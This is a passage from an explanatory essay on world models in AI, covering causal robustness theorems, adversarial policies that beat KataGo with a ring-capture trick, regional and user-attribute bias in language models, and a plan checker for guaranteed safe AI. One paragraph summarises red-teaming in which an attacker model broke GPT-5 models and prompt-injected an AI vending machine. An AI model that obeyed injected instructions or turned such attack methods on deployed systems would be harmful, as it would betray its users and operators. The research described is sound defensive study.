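A causal model explains the difference. The kind of animal determines the outline, whereas the ground depends on where farmers keep each animal. Moving to a new region replaces P(ground | animal) but leaves P(outline | animal) unchanged, just as pushing the barometer needle replaced one factor and left the others unchanged. A system that has this model and information about how the region differs would stop relying on the ground.

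| Photographs | Uses the ground | Uses the outline | Uses a causal model and knows the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Each animal on grass half the time | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% of cows on sand, 80% of camels on grass | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Same places as in training, but seen from a drone | 95% | 60% | 95% |

The last row shows that the outline is not always a robust cue. A drone's view distorts the cows' outlines but leaves the cows on grass, so the grass, the supposed shortcut, works better there. A heuristic works as long as the correlation behind it holds, and a causal model specifies which correlations will hold after a given change. The causal model helps only if the system or its user knows what the change is.

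### What Richens and Everitt proved

In this example, a causal model is enough to cope with a known change. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent also needs one if it has to cope with a large enough set of changes.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision based on what it can observe and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by a causal model like the one in the barometer example. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility. Classification meets this condition because labelling an animal a camel does not change the animal. The best way to decide must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.

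The changes are "local" interventions, which fix or transform a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are holding the needle at "low" and swapping its two readings. The changes also include mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies, but it cannot retrain or experiment in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

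If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the exact causal model of all the variables that influence the utility, including which variables affect which and all the probabilities. If the regret is at most δ, the decisions determine an approximate causal model. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links.

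### Recovering the causal model from decisions

The proof uses mixtures to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a harbour master in the barometer example has to open or close the harbour. Closing it gives a utility of 0.5. Opening it gives 1 if there is no storm and 0 if there is one. The chance of a storm when the air pressure is set to low is 0.8. An observer knows the utilities and wants to find this chance. The observer hides the needle, as the theorem allows.

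With low pressure, the harbour master closes the harbour, because opening it would give only 0.2 on average. With an intervention that prevents storms, she opens it. The observer then announces a mixture of low pressure with probability q and no storm with probability 1 − q. The chance of a storm is now 0.8q, so opening the harbour gives 1 − 0.8q on average. This equals 0.5 when q is 0.625, and there she switches from opening to closing. The observer sees only the switch and solves

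1 − p × 0.625 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.8.

For high pressure, the observer uses a mixture with an intervention that guarantees a storm, and gets a storm probability of 0.1. This differs from the 0.8 for low pressure, so pressure affects storms. Holding the needle at "low" and holding it at "high" both give 0.31, so the needle doesn't affect storms. In the full proof, the observer finds each variable's direct causes by fixing all the other variables and checking which of them change its probabilities.

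A harbour master with a regret of up to 0.05 can choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equally good. She may switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. A harbour master without the causal model has a larger regret. If she treats a pushed needle as a real reading, she closes the harbour and gets 0.5, when opening it would have given her an average of 0.69.

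### How much the theorem requires

The theorem requires a system to perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including some that nobody could carry out, such as preventing a storm. A system that faces only a few kinds of change could store a separate response to each, without a causal model, so the theorem doesn't imply that every reliable system has one. If a system lacks an adequate causal model, the theorem implies that at least one of these interventions would make it fail, but it doesn't show which one, or whether it will ever happen.

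The result holds for "almost all" decision tasks. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on its average. A more serious restriction is that the theorem excludes agents whose actions change the environment, which include most robots. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such agents. Like the theorem on multi-step goals, this one concerns the information in the agent's decisions, and the agent might not use that information in the form of a causal model.

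An agent that copes with changes it isn't told about needs at least as much knowledge as one that is told, because it could also handle announced changes by ignoring the announcement. The requirement therefore holds even if telling the agent about the change makes the task unrealistically easy.

The theorem also implies that training on records from one setting can't by itself guarantee robustness to every change in the set, because such records usually fit several causal models, as in the barometer example. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions on the new ward. To assess the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. A medical AI system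 with the same ability would need the same knowledge.

### New goals and new environments

An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach new goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose that when a robot presses a switch, a lamp and a heater both come on 90 per cent of the time and both stay off the other 10 per cent. The robot can use these probabilities alone to plan for any goal that involves the lamp, the heater or both, without knowing how they are wired.

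If the bulb breaks, whether the switch still turns on the heater depends on the wiring. If the current reaches the heater through the lamp, the heater won't come on. If the lamp is only an indicator that the heater powers, pressing the switch still turns on the heater 90 per cent of the time. A robot that has to warm the room needs to know the wiring to decide whether to press the switch or fetch another heater. Its transition model fits both wirings, because the lamp and the heater always changed together before the bulb broke.

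Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in one environment. They base this on their own example of two variables that change in the same time step. Their comparison combines two theorems with different settings, and the one on new environments covers only single decisions that don't change the environment. They also note that a transition model contains some causal knowledge, such as what pressing the switch does, and leave open exactly how much causal knowledge new goals require. But the broken bulb shows that an agent could pass every test with new goals and still fail after the first change to its surroundings.

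### Go programs that know the rules and still lose

A system can also fail when its transition model is perfect. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, uses the exact rules to work out the board after each move it considers. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead.

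In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, a superhuman setting. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

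It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

Search doesn't prevent this. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so KataGo can examine only a tiny fraction of what might follow. It relies on its network's estimates for the rest, and the network badly misjudges rings. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and its search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so it is poorly prepared for an opponent that plays very differently.

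These losses are consistent with another result in Richens and Everitt's paper, which shows that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find good decisions after any change the paper considers. A system can have that information and still be unable to compute the decisions. For example, the rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work it out for all of them. A correct transition model therefore does not guarantee that a system judges positions well or searches the continuations that matter.

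### Defences that stop only known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
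| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A transformer in place of the usual type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker won few games once the program searched more. But each defended program still lost to new versions of the ring attack. A human could deal with all these versions in much the same way, so the programs had apparently not learned the general idea of a ring.

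One attack on KataGo used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo needed to recapture, but the rules forbade the move because it would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring weakness came from the usual type of network, which builds up its assessment of the board from small patches. The transformer's losses count against this explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable, and they suspect that self-play training causes the weakness.

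*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives evidence of a related weakness in smaller games. An adversary removed selected actions from agents that had learned through self-play. Its advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a small poker game to 4.8 times in a larger one, and further training did not help the agents recover. Unlike the Go attackers, who play by the normal rules, this adversary changes what the agents are allowed to do.

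All these failures needed an opponent that searched for them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found in KataGo before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. When Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), he had a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A system can therefore be robust in ordinary use and still fail easily against someone who wants it to fail.

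Other Go programs share the ring weakness. The original attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, and humans have used the trick to beat several more programs. Different developers trained these programs separately, with similar methods. Products built on one language model share much more than a method, so an error in that model's picture of the world could reach all of them unless further training happened to correct it.

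### Broad training data as a rival explanation

Perhaps a system copes with whatever its training data covered, whether or not it has a world model. Training the taxi networks on random routes made them better at handling detours, but it gave them both more varied training data and a better map, so either could explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues' 2025 study of language models that simulate text-based environments tests coverage more directly. For a text-based science laboratory, they trained one simulator on 4,000 sessions by a single agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 sessions by each of four agents. As in the household and the online shop, they replayed agents' simulated sessions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate, so a ratio of 1 means that the actions an agent chose in the simulator succeeded in the real environment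 as often as its actions usually do.

For GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent outside the training data, the ratio rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the more varied one. The average for all four agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91. This is modest evidence that broader coverage helps. GPT-4o-mini usually succeeds at only about 13 per cent of the tasks, so the share of its replays that succeeded rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. The ratio did not change for GPT-4.1, and it fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

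Li and colleagues also tested household simulators on new room layouts and new types of room. Agents succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment, and the researchers conclude that the simulators had learned general rules instead of memorising particular rooms. The conclusion is reasonable, but the simulators received a full description of each room at the start, and drawers and cupboards worked as they had in training. The test changed the state but not the transitions, so it doesn't show how the simulators would perform if opening a drawer had a new effect.

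In the online shop, starting the simulator with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. Much of the problem was therefore that the simulator lacked information about the shop's stock, which is easier to supply with current data than with broader training.

Coverage and a world model can both explain the same robustness. When the data includes random interventions, like the harbour master's coin tosses, a model acquires causal knowledge from the breadth of its data. Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with this, because it does not depend on how an agent became robust.

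If a system does well only because its data covered similar cases, there is no reason to expect it to handle changes the data doesn't include. A causal model does give a reason to expect success, if it includes the variable that changes. The benefit of coverage can be narrow. After KataGo practiced against known attacks, slightly different rings of stones still defeated it.

Evidence about recent language models mostly concerns deliberate attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model and defender models against each other, so that as each side improved, the other got harder training examples. The attacker found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. It also used a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions, to successfully attack an AI-powered vending machine. GPT-5.6, the newest model in the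 study, was highly robust across a broad range of tests, but *GPT-Red* states that robustness "remains far from solved".

These results don't show whether GPT-5.6 has a better world model than its predecessors, or how it copes with accidental changes rather than attacks. StateBench has tested newer models, but it measures how well they track changes in longer problems, not whether they cope when the rules themselves change.

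### Judging robustness to a particular change

Someone who has to judge a system's robustness can proceed in three steps:

1. Describe the expected change as an intervention. Specify which variable or rule changes, by how much, and what stays the same.
2. Choose a test that includes a change of that kind.
3. Write down what a good result would leave unknown.

| Expected change | Test | What a good result leaves unknown |
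|---|---|---|
| Unusual situations under the same rules | Forced detours and long sequences of moves | Whether the system copes if the rules change |
| New goals in the same environment | Choices between multi-step goals | Whether it copes if the environment changes |
| A change in how something works | Predictions compared with experiments that make the change | Whether it copes with other changes, or larger ones |
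| Someone trying to make the system fail | Newly trained attackers against the final version | Whether a different or better-funded attack would work |

Finding an accurate map with a probe is not enough for any of these, because the system might not use the map, or the map might leave out what changes.

Suppose the city expects to close a bridge for repairs, which would remove only one street from the map. The right test for the assistant that gives driving directions is to close bridges in a simulation, including some that nearly all the recorded journeys cross, and check whether its routes are still valid. Even if they all are, the city won't know whether the assistant can predict the traffic jams that diverted drivers will cause on the remaining bridges. Testing that requires a trial closure or records of earlier closures.

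## What the answer tells you about fairness

A world model can matter for fairness in three ways. The system's model may be more accurate for some places and people than for others, as when a driving assistant has a good map of the city centre and a poor one of the outlying estates. The system may also model its user, and its answers may change with the user's apparent age, gender or income. Finally, some definitions of fairness refer to causes, so applying them requires a causal model, although that model doesn't have to be inside the system.

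### Comparing errors by region

Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places around the world leaves out those with fewer than 5,000 Wikipedia views. If such places are more common in some regions, a probe's score on the list understates the differences between regions. Averaging over the whole list hides these differences further, because the regions with the most entries dominate the average.

Godey and colleagues therefore calculated the error separately for each continent and country. In the Pythia models, the squared error fell on every continent as the models got larger, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For N regions with errors x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

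G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σ xᵢ),

where the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs of regions. It is 0 if every region has the same error and close to 1 if one region out of many has all of it. (Godey and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which doubles every value but doesn't affect comparisons.) The coefficient rose with model size, and they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

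That conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose a small model has squared errors of 100 in one region and 400 in another, and a larger model has errors of 25 and 200. The larger model is better in both regions, and the gap between the two errors falls from 300 to 175. But the second region's error rises from four times the first region's to eight times, and G rises from 0.30 to 0.39. Someone deciding whether to use the larger model in the second region should look at the error there, which has halved. The ratio matters more to someone who wants to know which region gained more.

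The probe can also introduce its own bias. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error, so it tends to fit regions with many places better than regions with few, even if the activations are equally informative about both. Giving each region the same total weight when fitting the probe would reduce this bias.

Gurnee and Tegmark's own error measure counts how many other places' predictions land closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does. This accounts for an error of 500 kilometres mattering more on the American east coast than in Siberia. But where the list contains few places, few predictions can land closer, so a badly covered region may get a misleadingly good score. An auditor should report the error in kilometres as well.

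Godey and colleagues looked for the source of the differences by counting country names in an extract from Pythia's training text. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries that were named more often, although the correlation was mild. A place's population made no difference.

### Asking the same question about every country

An auditor without access to activations can compare regions by asking a model for facts. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 language models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. If a is the model's answer and b the true value, the error is

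|a − b| / max(a, b).

A model that gives 8 million for a country of 10 million people has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Across income groups, it rose steadily from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones.

Any grouping of countries would show some gap between the best and worst groups by chance. Moayeri and colleagues therefore assigned the countries to seven groups at random, measured this gap, and averaged it over ten trials. For nearly every model, the gap between real regions was far larger than this baseline.

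The error formula may still exaggerate the gap for some statistics. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. The same 0.1-tonne mistake for a country that emits 15 tonnes per person gives an error below 0.01. Emissions were one of the statistics with the largest disparities, and poor countries usually emit little per person.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* that a model can have accurate geographical knowledge and still produce prejudiced answers. They gave language models the coordinates, address and surroundings of locations around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. On objective topics, the models ranked the locations well, with rank correlations of up to 0.89 for average temperature and 0.85 for infant mortality. But the models also rated residents of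 poorer places as less attractive, moral or intelligent, with correlations of up to 0.70 between these ratings and infant survival.

To compare models on such topics, Manvi and colleagues multiply three quantities:

bias = ρ × MAD × a².

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and a measure of living conditions, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. A model with ρ = 0.7 and MAD = 1.5 scores 1.05 if it always answers and 0.26 if it answers half the time. A model scores 0 if it refuses every question or rates every place the same. The study did not examine activations, so it is unclear whether the ratings came from an internal map of poverty or from separate associations with place names.

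### Missing facts, languages and web search

These results come from old models, but newer tests still find regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found substantial gaps in every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia.

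The size of the gap varies a lot with the questions. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income regions than on low-income ones, but the largest difference was 5.8 percentage points. There are gaps within rich countries too. *CARTE* (2026) found that models covered the French capital region better than the other regions, and that the regions ranked in the same order in three model families.

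An overall score can hide differences in accuracy between regions. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, models did worst on African and Asian content, but 78 per cent of the questions cover North America. A model that got 80 per cent of those right and 40 per cent of the rest would still score 71 per cent overall.

A wrong answer about a region can mean that the model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but can't produce it in the language of the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates the two cases by asking each question in its original language and in English. The four most advanced models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the twenty models with public weights did better in English. The facts that models missed in both languages were concentrated in certain countries.

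Researchers disagree about which problem is larger in Africa. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test about Nigeria, found that missing knowledge accounts for most of the gap, whereas an earlier test in 15 African languages found that language understanding was the main limitation. If a model can give a fact in English but not in an African language, better language training may help. If it can't give the fact in either language, it probably needs new training data or a source to consult.

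When a model from the company Cohere could search the web in WorldBench, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. But the model was looking up statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country. With retrieval from a database in *MultiGlobeQA*, the income gap had no consistent direction, and for Gemini 3 Flash it grew from 5.8 to 8.6 points. For news, search may add its own bias, since *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

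### The system's picture of its user

Some unfairness depends on who is asking. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) described ChatGPT using masculine forms for a user until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switching to feminine ones. They conjectured that chatbots contain a "User Model", an internal representation of the person they are talking to, and proposed a dashboard that would display it. They called the argument "tentative and untested" and pointed out that simple word statistics could explain the switch.

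The following year, they and their colleagues tested the idea on a Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion weights (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*). They needed conversations labelled with facts about the user but found no suitable collection, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a certain role, such as an older adult or someone with little schooling.

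They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and fitted linear probes to the activations at its last token. This sentence prompts the model to guess, so the probes might have detected a guess that the model would not otherwise make. However, probes fitted to the end of the user's own message were almost as accurate.

Chen and colleagues used this second set to change how the model represented the user. They added a vector to the activations in ten layers, asked 30 questions for each attribute, and had GPT-4 match each of two answers to a kind of user.

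| Attribute | Accuracy with the added sentence | Accuracy without it | Changes that GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 97% |

The last column shows that the represented attributes can affect the answers, but not that the effect is unfair. Advice on hairstyles for a formal event may reasonably depend on gender. Other changes are harder to defend. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

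Nineteen people then tried TalkTuner, a dashboard that displayed these attributes during a conversation and let users change them. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, well below the accuracy on the artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. The study included only eight men and eleven women, most of them students or researchers, so this difference may not hold for users in general.

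Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. When one set his status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A more accurate picture of the user would not have helped in these cases, because a woman whom the chatbot correctly represents as a woman may still get a less detailed answer. But errors can cause harm too. One man got suggestions for dresses because the chatbot represented him as a woman, and he would have welcomed advice based on his real gender.

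### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

The travel examples are anecdotes, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how apparent race and gender affect language models' hiring decisions. They gave the models pairs of résumés that differed only in details such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to interview the person. They instructed the models in every prompt not to discriminate. In simple tests the instruction worked, and the interview rates were nearly equal.

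The differences returned when the prompt also described a real company or asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. In one model, Mistral Small, the difference rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the company's statements about diversity from the prompt had little effect.

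The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They then edited the activations of four models with public weights. For each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, for example Black and white candidates, and took the difference as the direction for race, after scaling it for how much each activation varies. Let v be the activations at a token, u the direction with length 1, and b the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. The edit is

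v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If the averages for the two groups are 2 and 4, the edit sets every candidate to 3 and leaves the rest of the activations alone. They made this edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and were usually under 1 point. The models also lost a little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the smallest.

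Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black universities, and the edit largely removed the difference. The researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial examples, so this suggests that the models inferred race from the university and used it in the same way as when they inferred it from a name.

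This is good evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that understanding a model's representations matters for fairness, because the edit worked where instructions had failed. But the researchers found the bias by comparing decisions on paired résumés, which anyone can do without looking inside a model. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and it left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers use. The same edit could do harm in medicine, for example, where the right advice sometimes depends on the patient's sex.

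### Counterfactual fairness

Swapping the name on a résumé leaves everything else on it unchanged, including anything that earlier discrimination has affected. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition that takes those effects into account, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

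Let A be the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and let X be the other facts the system observes about a person. U stands for background factors that A does not affect, and Ŷ is the system's prediction or decision. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

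Both sides refer to the same person, so both are conditional on the facts actually observed.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50, in thousands a year. An auditor believes that

income = 40 + 2U − 6A,

where U covers skill and experience, and A is 1 for members of a group that employers underpay and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with A = 1 earns 48, so the lender refuses the loan. Kusner and colleagues work out what would have happened otherwise in three steps:

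1. Infer the background factors from the facts. Since 48 = 40 + 2U − 6, U is 7.
2. Set A to 0 and leave U unchanged.
3. Recalculate what depends on A. The income is now 40 + 14 = 54, and the lender approves the loan.

The decision depends on A, so the lender's rule is not counterfactually fair, even though the lender never asks about A. Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is fair in this sense if it uses only factors that A does not affect. One such rule is to approve everyone whose U is at least 5, which corresponds to an income of 50 without the pay penalty.

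| Applicant | Income | Income if A were different | Approved if income is at least 50 | Approved if U is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 7, A = 1 | 48 | 54 | No | Yes |
| U = 7, A = 0 | 54 | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| U = 4, A = 0 | 48 | 42 | No | No |

The lender can't observe U and has to calculate it from income and A, so to apply the fairer rule it has to collect the attribute it was ignoring. The rule may also cost the lender money. If the ability to repay depends on actual income, the first applicant is as risky as the third.

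Kusner and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they predicted first-year grades from data on 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 or 0.929 with their two fair methods.

### The auditor's causal model and the system's

The equation for income is part of the auditor's model. The lender's rule is a single comparison with 50 and contains no model, but the auditor can still judge whether it is fair. A system can also satisfy the definition without a causal model, for instance by approving everyone.

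A causal model inside the system doesn't guarantee fairness either. A lender with a perfect model of pay discrimination could use it to correct for the penalty, or to find underpaid people who have few alternatives and charge them more. An internal model matters most when people leave the correction to the system. A language model that reads a loan application and has to correct for past discrimination needs some representation of how discrimination affects pay.

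The distinction also explains why a system can pass one audit and fail another. If an auditor changes only A on the application form and leaves the income at 48, the lender refuses both versions, so the rule passes. The paired résumés work the same way. Counterfactual fairness also requires the auditor to recalculate the income, and the rule fails that test.

The recalculation depends on assumptions that data may be unable to test. Suppose U is spread symmetrically around 5, and a second auditor believes that for people with A = 1, income is 54 − 2U. This model gives the same distribution of incomes in each group as the first one. But under the second model, an applicant with A = 1 and an income of 48 has a U of 3, and would earn 46 with A = 0. The lender would refuse the loan either way, so the decision is fair. The second model is implausible, because it assumes that skill lowers pay in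 one group. But income data cannot rule it out, since nobody can observe the same person's income with both values of A.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call such models provisional. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that intuitive notions of fairness also rest on assumptions about causes, and that a causal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to publish the model along with the verdict, but two auditors who disagree about the model still need another way to settle their disagreement.

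### Whether anyone can switch race or sex

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, dispute the second of the three steps. They argue that people's schooling, pay and treatment by others are part of what it means to belong to a race or sex in a given society, rather than effects of a simple trait they had first. If so, there is no separate variable that an auditor can change before using the equations to calculate everything else.

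*Counterfactual Fairness* predates these arguments, but it answers a related objection, that race and sex cannot be causes because nobody can change them. Kusner and colleagues treat changing a person's race or sex as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which are possible. For example, employers can change the race that a recruiter perceives by hiding or randomising the names on job applications.

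The reply works for perceived race, because a recruiter's perception is separate from the rest of the résumé. It is less convincing when the change covers a person's whole life. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and that the choice can change the result. If the applicant's group also had worse schools, which lowered U by 2, a different A from birth would have given a U of 9 and an income of 58. Setting A to 0 only in the employer's eyes gives an income of 54. Because A now affects U, the rule based on U is fair if only the employer's perception changes, but not if A is different from birth. An auditor can avoid some of the confusion by stating which change the test assumes, such as a different name or a different school.

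### Accurate models of an unjust world

A more accurate world model can also make a system reproduce injustice more faithfully. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city uses arrest records to predict crime and decide where to send its police. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if their residents commit no more crimes. A system that predicts arrests perfectly will send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, and the arrests those officers make will appear to confirm the prediction.

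A causal model could help by separating how often people commit crimes from how closely the police watch them. But the city would have to choose to use it, and the model would need some evidence of crime that doesn't come from arrests.

Two of the works that Gurnee and Tegmark cite for their claim about robustness, fairness and safety attribute the harms mainly to training data and use. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that text from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that collecting more of it doesn't make it diverse. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2022) catalogue the risks of language models, including discrimination that models learn from their training text and harm from misuse. Neither argument depends on whether the model has a world model. On this view, someone who wants a fairer system should examine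 its training text and the setting in which people use it.

The hiring experiments show the limits of that advice. Karvonen and Marks found that the models favored Black and female candidates, whereas someone who expected them to copy the prejudices in their training text would probably have predicted the opposite. The setting wouldn't have revealed the bias either, since the same models treated the groups almost equally until the prompt described a real company. Only tests of the models' decisions uncovered it. Karvonen and Marks could then reduce the bias without changing the training data because they had found where the models represented race and gender.

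## What the answer tells you about safety

Finding a world model in a system can be a good or bad sign for safety, because a world model affects how well the system can predict the results of its actions, but not which results it favours. For example, a driving assistant that tracks which underpasses are flooded can send an ambulance around them, but someone who wanted to delay the ambulance could use the same information to send it into the water.

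*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of these risks.

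A world model is part of a system's intelligence, which is harder to separate from its goals in a finished product than in theory. A network trained only to predict text has no preferences about the world, but it models writers who do. If a user puts a goal in the prompt and does whatever the network predicts someone with that goal would do, the user and the network together pursue the goal.

### Checking a plan against a model

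One way to use knowledge for safety is to put it in a separate checker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a checker with three parts:

- The world model predicts what would happen in the world after each possible output of the AI.
- The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

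The AI that proposes the plans can be a network that nobody understands, because the world model is part of the system that checks them. For the ambulance, the specification might allow at most one journey in 100,000 to enter deep water. The world model would predict water levels and traffic. The verifier would then calculate an upper limit on the risk of each route, and dispatchers would receive only the routes that met the specification.

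The world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should overestimate harm. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe under every listed behaviour. For example, a route past a school would have to be safe whether or not a child steps into the road, a requirement that could rule out most routes.

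An accurate world model is no help if the specification is wrong. If the specification rules out only deep water, the verifier will approve a route across a weak bridge. Measures that usually correlate with safety can also stop doing so once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The verifier's proof must also be correct, and such proofs take a lot of work even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software.

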